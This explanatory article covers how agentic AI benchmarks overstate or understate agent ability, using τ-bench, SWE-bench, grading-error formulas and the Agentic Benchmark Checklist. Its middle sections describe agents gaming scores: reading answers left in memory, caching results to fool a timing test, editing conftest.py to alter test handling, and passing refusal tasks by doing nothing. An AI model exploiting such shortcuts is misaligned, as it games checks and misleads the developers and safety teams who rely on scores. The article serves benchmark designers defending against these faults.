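# Designing benchmarks for AI agents so that they do not overstate what agents can do

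## What an agentic benchmark measures

An agentic benchmark tests AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. The benchmark supplies the tasks, runs the agent on them and scores the results, usually as the percentage of tasks completed. The score can be too high or too low, because an agent may succeed without the ability the benchmark is meant to test, or fail for unrelated reasons. Much of the research on benchmark design concerns how these errors arise and how to prevent them.

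Older AI benchmarks mostly compared a model's answer with a label, as in a multiple-choice exam. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, explain why agents are harder to test. Benchmark designers have to build a working environment with tools and judge results that have no fixed form, such as a set of edits to files.

The *task* is a single problem, with instructions and a success criterion. The *environment* is whatever the agent can inspect and change, such as a code repository or a database. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and returns the result of each action to it. The *grader* determines whether the agent succeeded. It can be a set of software tests, a text comparison, a check of the environment's final state, or another language model. The *harness* is the benchmark's own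 code, which sets up the tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and saves a record of the run, called the *trace*. The *score* is the average of the grader's verdicts over all tasks.

An agentic benchmark measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it did. A flight-booking agent can say it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the final message would count that as a success.

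### A flight booking in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. The airline's database lists 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can access only through tools. Six of its 13 tools change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a trip. The others let the agent look things up, calculate, or hand the customer over to a human.

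The agent also receives a written policy. Under this policy, a booking may use at most one travel certificate, basic economy flights cannot be changed, and the agent must list the details of any change and get a clear yes before making it. The software enforces some of the rules, but many exist only in the document, so an agent that misreads it can break them. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

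In one task the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20. Under her hidden instructions, she will not leave before 11 a.m., wants economy, and prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop. If several flights qualify, she takes the cheapest. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She would like to pay with both of her travel certificates, but if she can use only one, she wants to use the larger one and put the rest on a particular credit card. The instructions also require the simulated customer to volunteer no information.

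The customer first asks only for a flight from New York to Seattle. In the successful run that Yao and colleagues print, the agent asks for her customer number, the date, the cabin and a few other details, looks up her profile and finds two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She mentions the 11 o'clock limit only after the agent offers her these flights. The agent then finds two connecting options that leave in the evening, at $255 and $261, and she chooses the cheaper one. She asks to use both certificates, the agent explains that the policy allows one, and she agrees to put $250 on the larger certificate and $5 on the card. Her gold membership entitles her to three free bags in economy. The agent has to work this out from the policy, because the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

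When the customer ends the conversation, the grader compares the final database with the one that the correct booking would have produced. The reward is a product of two factors, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, so one extra paid bag in Mia Li's booking would make the whole task a failure. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task required, such as a price the customer wanted to know. The agent can take any route through the conversation, provided it uses no more than 30 actions, counting both tool calls and replies.

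This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The hidden instructions specify payment in detail because a customer with no stated preference might choose a different card on each run, and a correct booking would then fail the comparison. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the result and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They acknowledge that an agent can still earn full marks if it violates the policy by making the right booking without first getting the customer's confirmation.

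The airline tasks seem to test whether an agent can apply unfamiliar rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tried, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell by only 4.4 percentage points. However, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Τ bench*.

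### A bug report in SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, to 12 popular open-source Python projects. Only accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and added or changed tests were kept, and further checks reduced these to 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The maintainers' patches edited about 33 lines on average.

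The grader applies the agent's patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, give the rule in compact form. Let b be the repository before the fix, g the maintainers' patch, and b ⊕ g the repository with that patch applied. Write t(s) = 1 if test t passes in state s, and 0 if it fails. Two sets of tests follow:

- fail-to-pass tests, F: t(b) = 0 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1
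- pass-to-pass tests, P: t(b) = 1 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1

An agent's patch resolves the issue if the patched codebase passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The fail-to-pass tests check that the fix works, and the pass-to-pass tests check that it has broken nothing else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

One of the issues concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. When a certain setting was on, Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" incorrectly. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found and changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The model got no credit for the half of the problem it had solved, because it failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off.

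Both sets of tests depend on the maintainers' patch, so they may reject a correct fix written in a different way. Jimenez and colleagues addressed part of this problem by removing tasks whose tests call a function introduced in the maintainers' patch, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Tests can also be too weak, and Zhu and colleagues cite cases in which a wrong patch passes.

SWE-bench was first used to test language models that were not acting as agents. In the 2023 experiments, each model received an issue and some retrieved files and wrote one patch. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Developers later gave the same kind of task to agents that can search the repository and run code. Anthropic reports that the leading models score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset with manually vetted tests that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI has since moved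 away from the subset. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the subset as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks have entered training data.

### Long tasks and multi-turn tasks

An agent working on a SWE-bench issue may open dozens of files, run tests, revise its patch and go on for hundreds of steps, all from a single message. Anthropic calls such a run multi-turn because the model acts and observes over many rounds. For judging benchmarks, it is more useful to call a task multi-turn only when a user or another party sends further messages that affect the outcome. By this definition, the SWE-bench task is long but single-turn. A long run on one complete message can test planning and persistence, but not whether the agent notices that a detail is missing, asks for it, and changes course when the answer comes.

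Different forms of multi-turn benchmark test quite different things. The simplest form is the fixed transcript, in which the model reads a conversation written in advance and the grader scores its next reply, so nothing the model writes affects later turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a benchmark as a collection of pairs (h_t, y_t), each a history and a target reply. It puts MT-Bench, an early set of 80 two-turn dialogues, largely in this group.

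Other benchmarks string together separable subtasks. A user asks for a summary, then a shorter one, then a translation, and a grader can score each answer by itself. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) calls such conversations episodic and finds that most earlier multi-turn benchmarks, including MT-Bench, have this form. A benchmark can have both a fixed script and separable subtasks. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a survey by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists the usual patterns as recollection, expansion, refinement and follow-up. Laban and Hayashi object that the model never has to piece together one request from details scattered over several messages, though real users often make this necessary.

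In real interaction, the agent's choices change what it learns next. Li and colleagues express this by drawing the next input q_{t+1} from a distribution P(· | h_t, r_t), which depends on the model's latest reply r_t as well as on the history h_t. τ-bench is interactive in this sense. Its simulated customer, Mia Li, mentioned the 11 o'clock limit because the agent had shown her two early flights. If the agent had booked one of them without asking, it would never have learned of the limit. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), also lets the simulated customer act on the environment.

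By this definition, a coding agent working alone in a repository also interacts with something, since each test it runs may reveal a new error. The agent can learn from the repository how the program behaves, but only a person, or a simulation of one, can tell it about a wish that the original message left out.

### Vague users and exact benchmarks

In discussions of benchmarks, "loose" can describe either a user's request or the benchmark itself, and confusing the two leads to bad advice. A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out details needed to do the job, and Laban and Hayashi cite studies of conversation logs in which such requests are common. A *loosely specified benchmark* is defective because its designers left unclear, or did not enforce, what the agent may do, what the task tests or what counts as success.

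A good benchmark can include very vague users. Mia Li's first message omits almost everything that determines whether the booking is right, yet only one final state of the database counts as correct. Wu and colleagues do something similar for programming, with a simulated developer who may report that exported dates come out a day early, or may only complain that "the export looks off", and may add a wrong guess at the cause. They fix in advance which facts the developer can reveal and how the developer behaves at each turn, and leave the exact wording to the language model playing the developer. They run tests after every turn, however vague the complaint was.

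Anthropic reports a case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The instructions for one task asked for a script but did not specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. An agent could therefore write a perfect script and still fail. It had nobody to ask and no document to consult for the missing location.

Leaving a detail out of a task is fair only if the agent can recover it. Anthropic's rule that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description is right for single-turn tasks. In a multi-turn task, the agent must be able to get each of those details from the message, the policy, the environment or the user's answer to a reasonable question. A terse bug report is therefore a fair test if the agent can question the person who wrote it, but if the agent can't and the grader accepts only one reading, the test is partly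 one of luck.

### Overestimation and underestimation

A benchmark can overestimate or underestimate an agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues tie both errors to two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. A shortcut, meaning a way to obtain the score without the capability, inflates the result, and an impossible task lowers it. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A weak test inflates the result by accepting wrong work, and an overly rigid test lowers it by rejecting correct work.

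τ-bench has produced errors of both kinds. Some of its customers ask for things the airline must refuse, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent which returned empty responses passed those tasks. In the other direction, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy and reached a better result for the customer than the answer key allowed for. The grader recorded a failure.

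A benchmark can greatly underestimate what an agent can do. One model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key gave 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold. The two scores alone do not show how much of the gain came from each change.

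Many people act on benchmark scores. Zhu and colleagues drew most of their sample of 17 benchmarks from those used by leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified scores have become standard in announcements of new models, and it tracks such coding abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Companies that build on these models use scores to choose between them. Qodo, a code-review start-up, was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 until it replaced its one-shot coding tests with longer agentic ones. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers of AI models, runs the airline tasks continuously and automatically uses the results to decide where to send traffic, according to its *τ²-Bench* page.

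Errors in a score have different consequences for these users. A firm that trusts an inflated score may deploy an agent that cannot serve its customers. For a safety team, a score that is too low can be the more dangerous mistake, because the team may then release a model without the precautions its real abilities call for.

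## Theory: when a score supports a claim about capability

A score supports a claim about capability when both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions, task validity and outcome validity, hold. Together they form a chain of two equivalences:

agent has the capability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader reports success

Task validity is the equivalence on the left, and outcome validity is the one on the right. Each can fail in either direction, which gives four basic faults. Zhu and colleagues' review of existing benchmarks contains examples of all four.

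| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can complete the task without the capability | Too high | KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where the agent's code could read them |
| The agent has the capability but cannot complete the task | Too low | Websites in WebArena, a test of web browsing, limited the number of requests and so stopped agents from finishing |
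| The grader passes a task that the agent did not complete | Too high | CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, gave credit for one kind of database attack whenever the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database had not executed it |
| The grader fails a task that the agent completed | Too low | Websites used in OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed after its release, and the grader kept looking for page elements that no longer existed |

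Sometimes it is unclear which condition a fault violates. In τ-bench, for example, an agent can pass tasks with forbidden requests by returning empty responses. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity in their overview but list it under outcome checks in their detailed findings. Both readings are reasonable, because they depend on what the task is. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, an idle agent completes it without knowing the rules, so the task is at fault. The grader is at fault if the agent was supposed to recognise and refuse the request, since it passed an agent that did neither. Designers have to decide what counts as completing the task before they can tell which part to repair.

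### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent really completes a fraction c of the tasks. The grader wrongly passes a fraction a of its failures and wrongly fails a fraction b of its successes. The observed score p is then

p = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

The first term counts real successes that pass, and the second counts failures that pass. With a = 10% and b = 5%, three agents of different ability would get these scores:

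| True success rate | Real successes that pass | Failures that pass | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 38% | 6% | 44% |
| 80% | 76% | 2% | 78% |

Grading errors nearly double the weakest agent's score and lower the strongest agent's by two percentage points. A weak agent fails often, which gives the grader many chances to pass a failure by mistake, while a strong agent mostly succeeds, so its score is mainly affected by successes marked as failures.

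To find where the two errors cancel, subtract c from both sides:

p − c = a − c(a + b)

The difference is zero when c = a/(a + b), which is two thirds in this example. Scores are too high when c is below that value and too low when it is above. When c equals that value, the average score is exactly right even though the grader gets one verdict in 15 wrong. The value is 100% for a grader that errs only by being too lenient, and zero for one that errs only by being too strict.

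*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models acting as judges. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the two kinds of error cancel out when 75% of the answers are right.

The formula can also be written p = a + (1 − a − b)c, which means that grading errors shrink the differences between agents. With the rates in the table, each real gain of one percentage point raises the score by 0.85 points, so the 40-point gap between the two better agents appears as 34. The ranking is still correct if a + b is below 1 and the error rates are the same for every agent. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two agents and still be misleading about whether either is good enough to use.

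If a and b are known, the true rate follows:

c = (p − a)/(1 − a − b)

The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. For Lee and colleagues' judge, it turns an observed score of 30% into a true score of zero, because wrongly accepted answers alone would produce that 30%. People have to regrade a sample of the work to estimate a and b. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for this judge and score, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 regraded examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable for a weak grader because the divisor 1 − a − b is then close to zero.

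A scorer's error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an interactive evaluation in which an automatic scorer put one test condition 11.3 percentage points ahead of another. Correcting the scores separately for each condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the apparent advantage may have come entirely from the scorer.

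The false-pass rate a probably varies between agents, because it depends on what an agent does when it cannot do the task properly. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, even though its true success rate is zero if success means recognising and refusing forbidden requests. An agent that tries to help and makes a forbidden change fails those same tasks. The false-pass rate could be very high for an agent that is good at finding other ways to pass.

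### Protocol validity and the gap G

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, address this problem with the idea of *protocol validity*. A benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs the intended capability to earn the score. They define the protocol as everything that lies between the task and the score, P = {E, I, S, V}:

- E, the environment in which the agent works
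- I, the information flow, which covers what the agent can find out while it works
- S, the scoring function, which assigns credit
- V, the verification mechanism, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way

Scoring and verification are separate because an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. In one timing test, the harness ran the agent's program a few times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent wrote a program that stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. The measured time was correct, and storing results is ordinary programming practice. But the test was supposed to measure the speed of the calculation, and the protocol didn't check that the program did the calculation during the timed run.

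Shao and colleagues trace such failures through three steps, which they call expose, exploit and mislead. The protocol makes a shortcut available, the agent uses it, and the resulting score overstates the agent's ability. An audit has to establish each step separately. In a database task, the harness had left the expected results where the agent could read them, but the agent ignored them and wrote a genuine solution, so its score was sound. Another task, meant to test search, asked for an efficient network of comparisons for sorting 16 inputs. The agent submitted a published design and got full marks. A score can also mislead without an exploit. When an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary, the harness gave it a perfect score.

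The size of the distortion is the *Mislead gap*:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, S_intended is the score on the same task without it, and G is S_exploit minus S_intended. In one constructed test, the task was to write a program that works out from data which variables cause which others. The data happened to list causes before their effects, and a program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut, so G was 0.621.

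Calculating G requires a sound value for S_intended, for example from a second run after the designers have closed the shortcut. But if they cut off web access to hide a published answer, the agent may also lose documentation it was entitled to use. S_intended would then be too low and G too large.

Protocol validity is a weaker requirement than Zhu and colleagues' pair of equivalences, because the capability must be necessary for success but need not be sufficient. An impossible task meets this definition, since no agent can succeed at it with or without the capability. Shao and colleagues found a task whose inconsistent configuration could force a score of zero whatever the agent did, and they accept that validity should cover such cases. But neither their definition nor G captures them, so an audit built on these two ideas will mostly find scores that are too high.

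### Why realism opens new paths to the score

Benchmarks have become more realistic by letting agents see and do more, and each addition has brought new shortcuts. A model can memorise the answers to a fixed set of questions. An agent may be able to steer a simulated user or a model acting as judge. In a sandbox, it may work out the pattern the software uses to generate tasks, and in a full copy of a software project it may find the tests or the reference solution. If the benchmark gives feedback on repeated attempts, the agent can use it to reconstruct a hidden answer.

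These openings are hard to avoid because agents often need the same access to do the job. A coding agent needs to read files, run tests and change the project's settings, but in SWE-bench an edit to a settings file called conftest.py can change how the testing software treats the agent's patch. A web agent needs a browser, but in WebArena the browser could also open local files that revealed the task's configuration. Shao and colleagues conclude that every action that can raise the score is effectively part of the task, whether or not the designers intended it.

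The same reasoning applies to multi-turn benchmarks. A simulated customer makes a test more realistic, but an agent that got this customer to reveal all its hidden instructions at once would be exploiting a weakness that few real customers have.

More capable agents can find shortcuts that earlier ones missed, so a protocol may be valid for one generation of models and invalid for the next. Many shortcuts are easy to block without making the tasks less realistic, for example by using fresh inputs for each timed run. Designers have to check for shortcuts again whenever the tasks, the harness or the agents change.

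### What a single message can hide

The errors discussed so far can affect any benchmark. A benchmark that gives the agent the whole task in one message may also overstate how well the agent would do with a real user. The two main arguments for this are that small errors compound over a long task and that early wrong assumptions persist.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the compounding argument in its simplest form. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The number of steps at which the success rate drops to s is

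H = ln(s)/ln(p)

If every step of a task must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a five-step task, the two agents would score 95% and 99.5%. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore make them look almost equal, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

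Compounding error is a good argument against short benchmarks, but it has little to do with whether a user takes part, because errors can also compound in a long single-turn task, such as a SWE-bench issue. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this directly by having models follow a series of operations, such as updating account balances, that arrived either one per turn or all in one prompt. As the number of operations grew, success fell at about the same rate in both versions, though it started from a lower level in the single-prompt version. This suggests that the number of dependent steps matters more than the number of messages, but the result may not hold for current agents, because the tasks were artificial and the models mostly small or old.

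In interactive use, an agent can fail because it makes wrong assumptions about what the user wants. Let u be the chance that the agent works from the right requirements, and s the chance that it then succeeds. If wrong requirements always lead to failure, the overall success rate is u × s. A single-turn task with a complete message measures only s, because u is 1 if the agent reads the message correctly. Suppose that s is 80% and a user's request leaves out three details, each of which the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting right. Then u is 0.9³, or about 73%, and the agent succeeds about 58% of the time.

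Laban and Hayashi suggest why u can be low. Models often propose a solution before they have all the details, and they performed worse in conversations where they did so early, perhaps because these solutions contained guesses that conflicted with what the user said later. Models also rely too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises other research finding that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is.

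That last finding also shows how interaction can help an agent. A user may notice a mistake that the agent would have left uncorrected in a single-turn task, so a multi-turn score can be higher than u × s, or even higher than s.

### How far errors compound in practice

The formula p^t assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues present these assumptions as simplifications, and relaxing them changes the result a great deal.

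The formula underestimates the completion rate when reliability varies between tasks. Suppose an agent is 100% reliable per step on half of the tasks and 98% reliable on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks rather than the 61% given by the formula, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in one at a time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes after 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering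 did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. This effect matters most on tasks where an agent can recover from a mistake, because later errors make no difference on a task that one error ruins.

Agents often recover from their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 traces of agents using computers and websites and identified 1,403 errors. Without help, the agents fixed 54.8% of the errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. If an agent has a 1% error rate per step and every error is fatal, its chance of completing 50 steps is 61%. If it recovers from 54.8% of its errors and only the rest are fatal, the chance rises to about 80%.

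That estimate is rough, because fixing every error does not guarantee success. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Both recovery and success may also be more likely on easier tasks, so the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% probably overstates how much recovery contributes to success.

Recovery rates differ widely between models. *GTAGym* (2026) measures how often agents recovered within ten decisions of their first error in a set of video-game tasks. The rate was 65.7% for OpenAI's Astra and 49.3% for its Sol, but only 22% to 26% for models from four other families. A calculation that assumes no recovery would therefore be much less accurate for Astra than for the others.

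Researchers have also tried to use overall success rates to infer whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The data come from the research organisation METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fitted these data well. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the risk to change, and found that the risk fell as a task went on for every AI model. Because of this result, Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

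*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length are not enough to determine whether the risk of failure declines during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier ones. The average success rate then falls more slowly with length, as it would if the risk were declining, even when the risk is constant or rising within every task.

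Repeated runs provide a better test. If the risk of failure is constant, two separate runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. The later release gives less consistent results. Zhao also suggests another explanation, that tasks may become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same task several times at several lengths, and METR's data do not include such runs. Measuring the effect of missing information requires a similar experiment, in which a model gets the same task once in a complete message and once over several turns.

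## What the checklists require

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, turns task validity and outcome validity into requirements that designers can check. The full list, in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items: 10 on the task, 20 on the grader and 13 on the published report. A benchmark earns one point for each applicable item it meets.

To compile the list, Zhu and colleagues started with 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at academic conferences. They classed 25 of these as agentic and worked with a final set of 17. They collected good practices and known faults from these benchmarks, then added advice from fields such as software testing and lessons from building benchmarks themselves. For instance, the rule that agents must have no access to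 the answers draws on Cybench, a hacking benchmark that prevented such access, and SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that allowed it. The item on confidence intervals relies on research about evaluation, with no benchmark cited as an example to follow. The list therefore reflects the faults that people had noticed by early 2025, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be incomplete.

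### Checks on the task

Three of the ten task items concern tools. The instructions must state the version of each tool, such as Python, because an agent that writes good code for the wrong version fails for a reason unrelated to its skill. Any outside service the agent needs must stay available throughout the run. If one goes down, the harness must stop or handle the error so it does not count the outage as the agent's failure.

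Three more requirements concern the environment. The harness must delete files and data from earlier runs, which could help one agent or break the task for another. The agent must not be able to access the answers. The setup must also stay the same over time so that a score from March can be compared with one from October, which rules out live websites.

The other four concern the quality of the tasks. Designers must check that the reference answers are correct and that each task has a solution. They should also supply an *oracle solver*, a program that completes every task automatically. If the oracle fails, either the task is broken or the grader rejects correct work. SWE-bench uses the maintainers' own patches as its oracle. Because an oracle submits only correct work, running it cannot show whether the grader also accepts incorrect work.

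The last task item covers that gap by requiring an implementation with no weaknesses that let an agent pass without doing the task. This is the hardest item to verify because designers must show that no such weakness exists. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

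### Checks on each kind of grader

How a benchmark grades agents determines which of the 20 outcome items apply to it. Eight apply to τ-bench, which compares databases and searches the agent's messages for required text. Only one applies to MLE-bench, which ranks an agent's machine-learning work against human competitors' entries.

| Grader | What the items require | Errors they prevent |
|---|---|---|
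| Match with a whole answer | Accept equivalent wording and extra words | Rejecting a correct answer because of its phrasing |
| Search for text within an answer | The same, and also handle negation, resist lists of every possible answer, and use answers that are hard to guess | Passing "not blue" as "blue", or passing an answer that names every colour |
| Language model as judge | Give evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and resist manipulation | Wrong verdicts in either direction |
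| Prewritten software tests | Have people check the tests, and measure their quality objectively | Passing faulty code or rejecting valid code |
| Tests on generated inputs | Cover unusual cases and all relevant kinds of input, and use inputs that affect the result | Passing code that works only in ordinary cases |
| Tests of a user's whole workflow | Exercise every relevant part of the program, and give the same result each time | Missing faults, or failing good code at random |
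| Comparison of final states | Include every successful end state, check what should have stayed the same, and choose states that trivial changes cannot produce | Rejecting a valid alternative, overlooking damage, or passing an idle agent |
| Final answer to a reasoning task | State the required format and make lucky guesses unlikely | Failures of format and successes by chance |
| Measure of quality | Choose a measure that an agent cannot raise without doing the work | Inflated scores |

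One checklist item requires tests to use inputs that affect the result. For example, many AI programs use a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the tests supply only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass, so even many correct tests would not show whether the code works.

Objective measures of test quality include coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. None of the three benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed on this item used an objective measure. Coverage is limited because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right.

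Some of these requirements are in tension. A grader that accepts more phrasings of a correct answer will probably accept more wrong answers too, and a stricter grader may reject more correct ones. Designers therefore need to measure both the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b from the earlier formula after each change to the grader.

### What the published report should contain

The reporting items cover faults that designers can't remove. Zhu and colleagues scored ten popular open-source benchmarks on every applicable item, so their results also serve as a small survey of reporting practice.

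| Purpose | Requirement | Benchmarks that met it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders check the benchmark | Publish at least some of the tasks | 10 |
| | Publish the evaluation code | 9 |
| Prevent scores based on memorised tasks | Take measures against contamination, such as a private test set | 3 |
| | Plan regular updates | 1 |
| Make clear what the score measures | Explain how the tasks relate to the capability | 10 |
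| | State whether the benchmark evaluates models, scaffolds or both | 10 |
| Disclose faults | Describe steps to prevent, find and correct them | 8 |
| | Discuss the likely effects of those that remain | 6 |
| | Estimate those effects numerically | 3 |
| Prevent misreading of results | Report statistical uncertainty | 1 |
| | Explain how to read the results in light of known faults | 2 |
| | Report a human or other non-AI baseline | 6 |
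| | Report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

Designers usually published their tasks and explained what they were for, but few gave readers a way to judge how far a score might be wrong. Even these totals are generous, because only Cybench and MLE-bench met the item on how to interpret flawed results, and Zhu and colleagues gave them the point for having no significant flaws in their evaluation rather than for any guidance they offered.

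Testing a trivial agent is the easiest check to run. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, got credit for it, by reporting the results of a plain search engine. The same check on τ-bench would have shown before release that an idle agent outscored the agent based on GPT-4o on the airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate good reporting by rewriting the report for BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query. A recheck of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They use this error rate, e, to adjust each system's published score, p₀:

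μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

The leading system's score drops from 74.9% to about 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. Based on the adjusted scores, it could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.

An interval and a range of ranks are more informative than a bare score, but this adjustment probably goes in the wrong direction. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the observed score, p = a + (1 − a − b)c, with both error rates set to e, but Zhu and colleagues put the reported score where the true rate, c, belongs. Solving for the true rate gives

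c = (p₀ − e)/(1 − 2e) = (74.9 − 11.65)/(100 − 23.3) ≈ 82.5%

Their correction would be right if the grader were wrong on 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures, but a faulty reference query mostly makes the grader reject correct answers, because few wrong answers will happen to match it. Unless the systems have learned the same mistakes from BIRD's training data, their true success rates are probably higher than the published ones. Anyone who corrects a score this way should first find out which kind of error the grader makes.

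### The revision of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. An agent passes if it achieves one of several specified results. A separate check detects each result, and two of these checks were faulty.

One fault was in the log check described earlier, which counted a command as successful if it appeared in the log. This inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

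The other check recorded whether anything had contacted a certain target. The agent was supposed to make the application contact the target, but it could also do so directly. In trial runs, agents passed this check so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. When they blocked agents from contacting the target directly, the success rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Both checks tested for a sign that usually accompanies success, but the agents could produce it without succeeding. The fix was to check for the effect itself, or to ensure that only the intended action could produce the sign. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the overall improvement, which the paper reports as a 33-point reduction in overestimation. That figure seems to be the larger of the two effects, rounded, rather than their sum.

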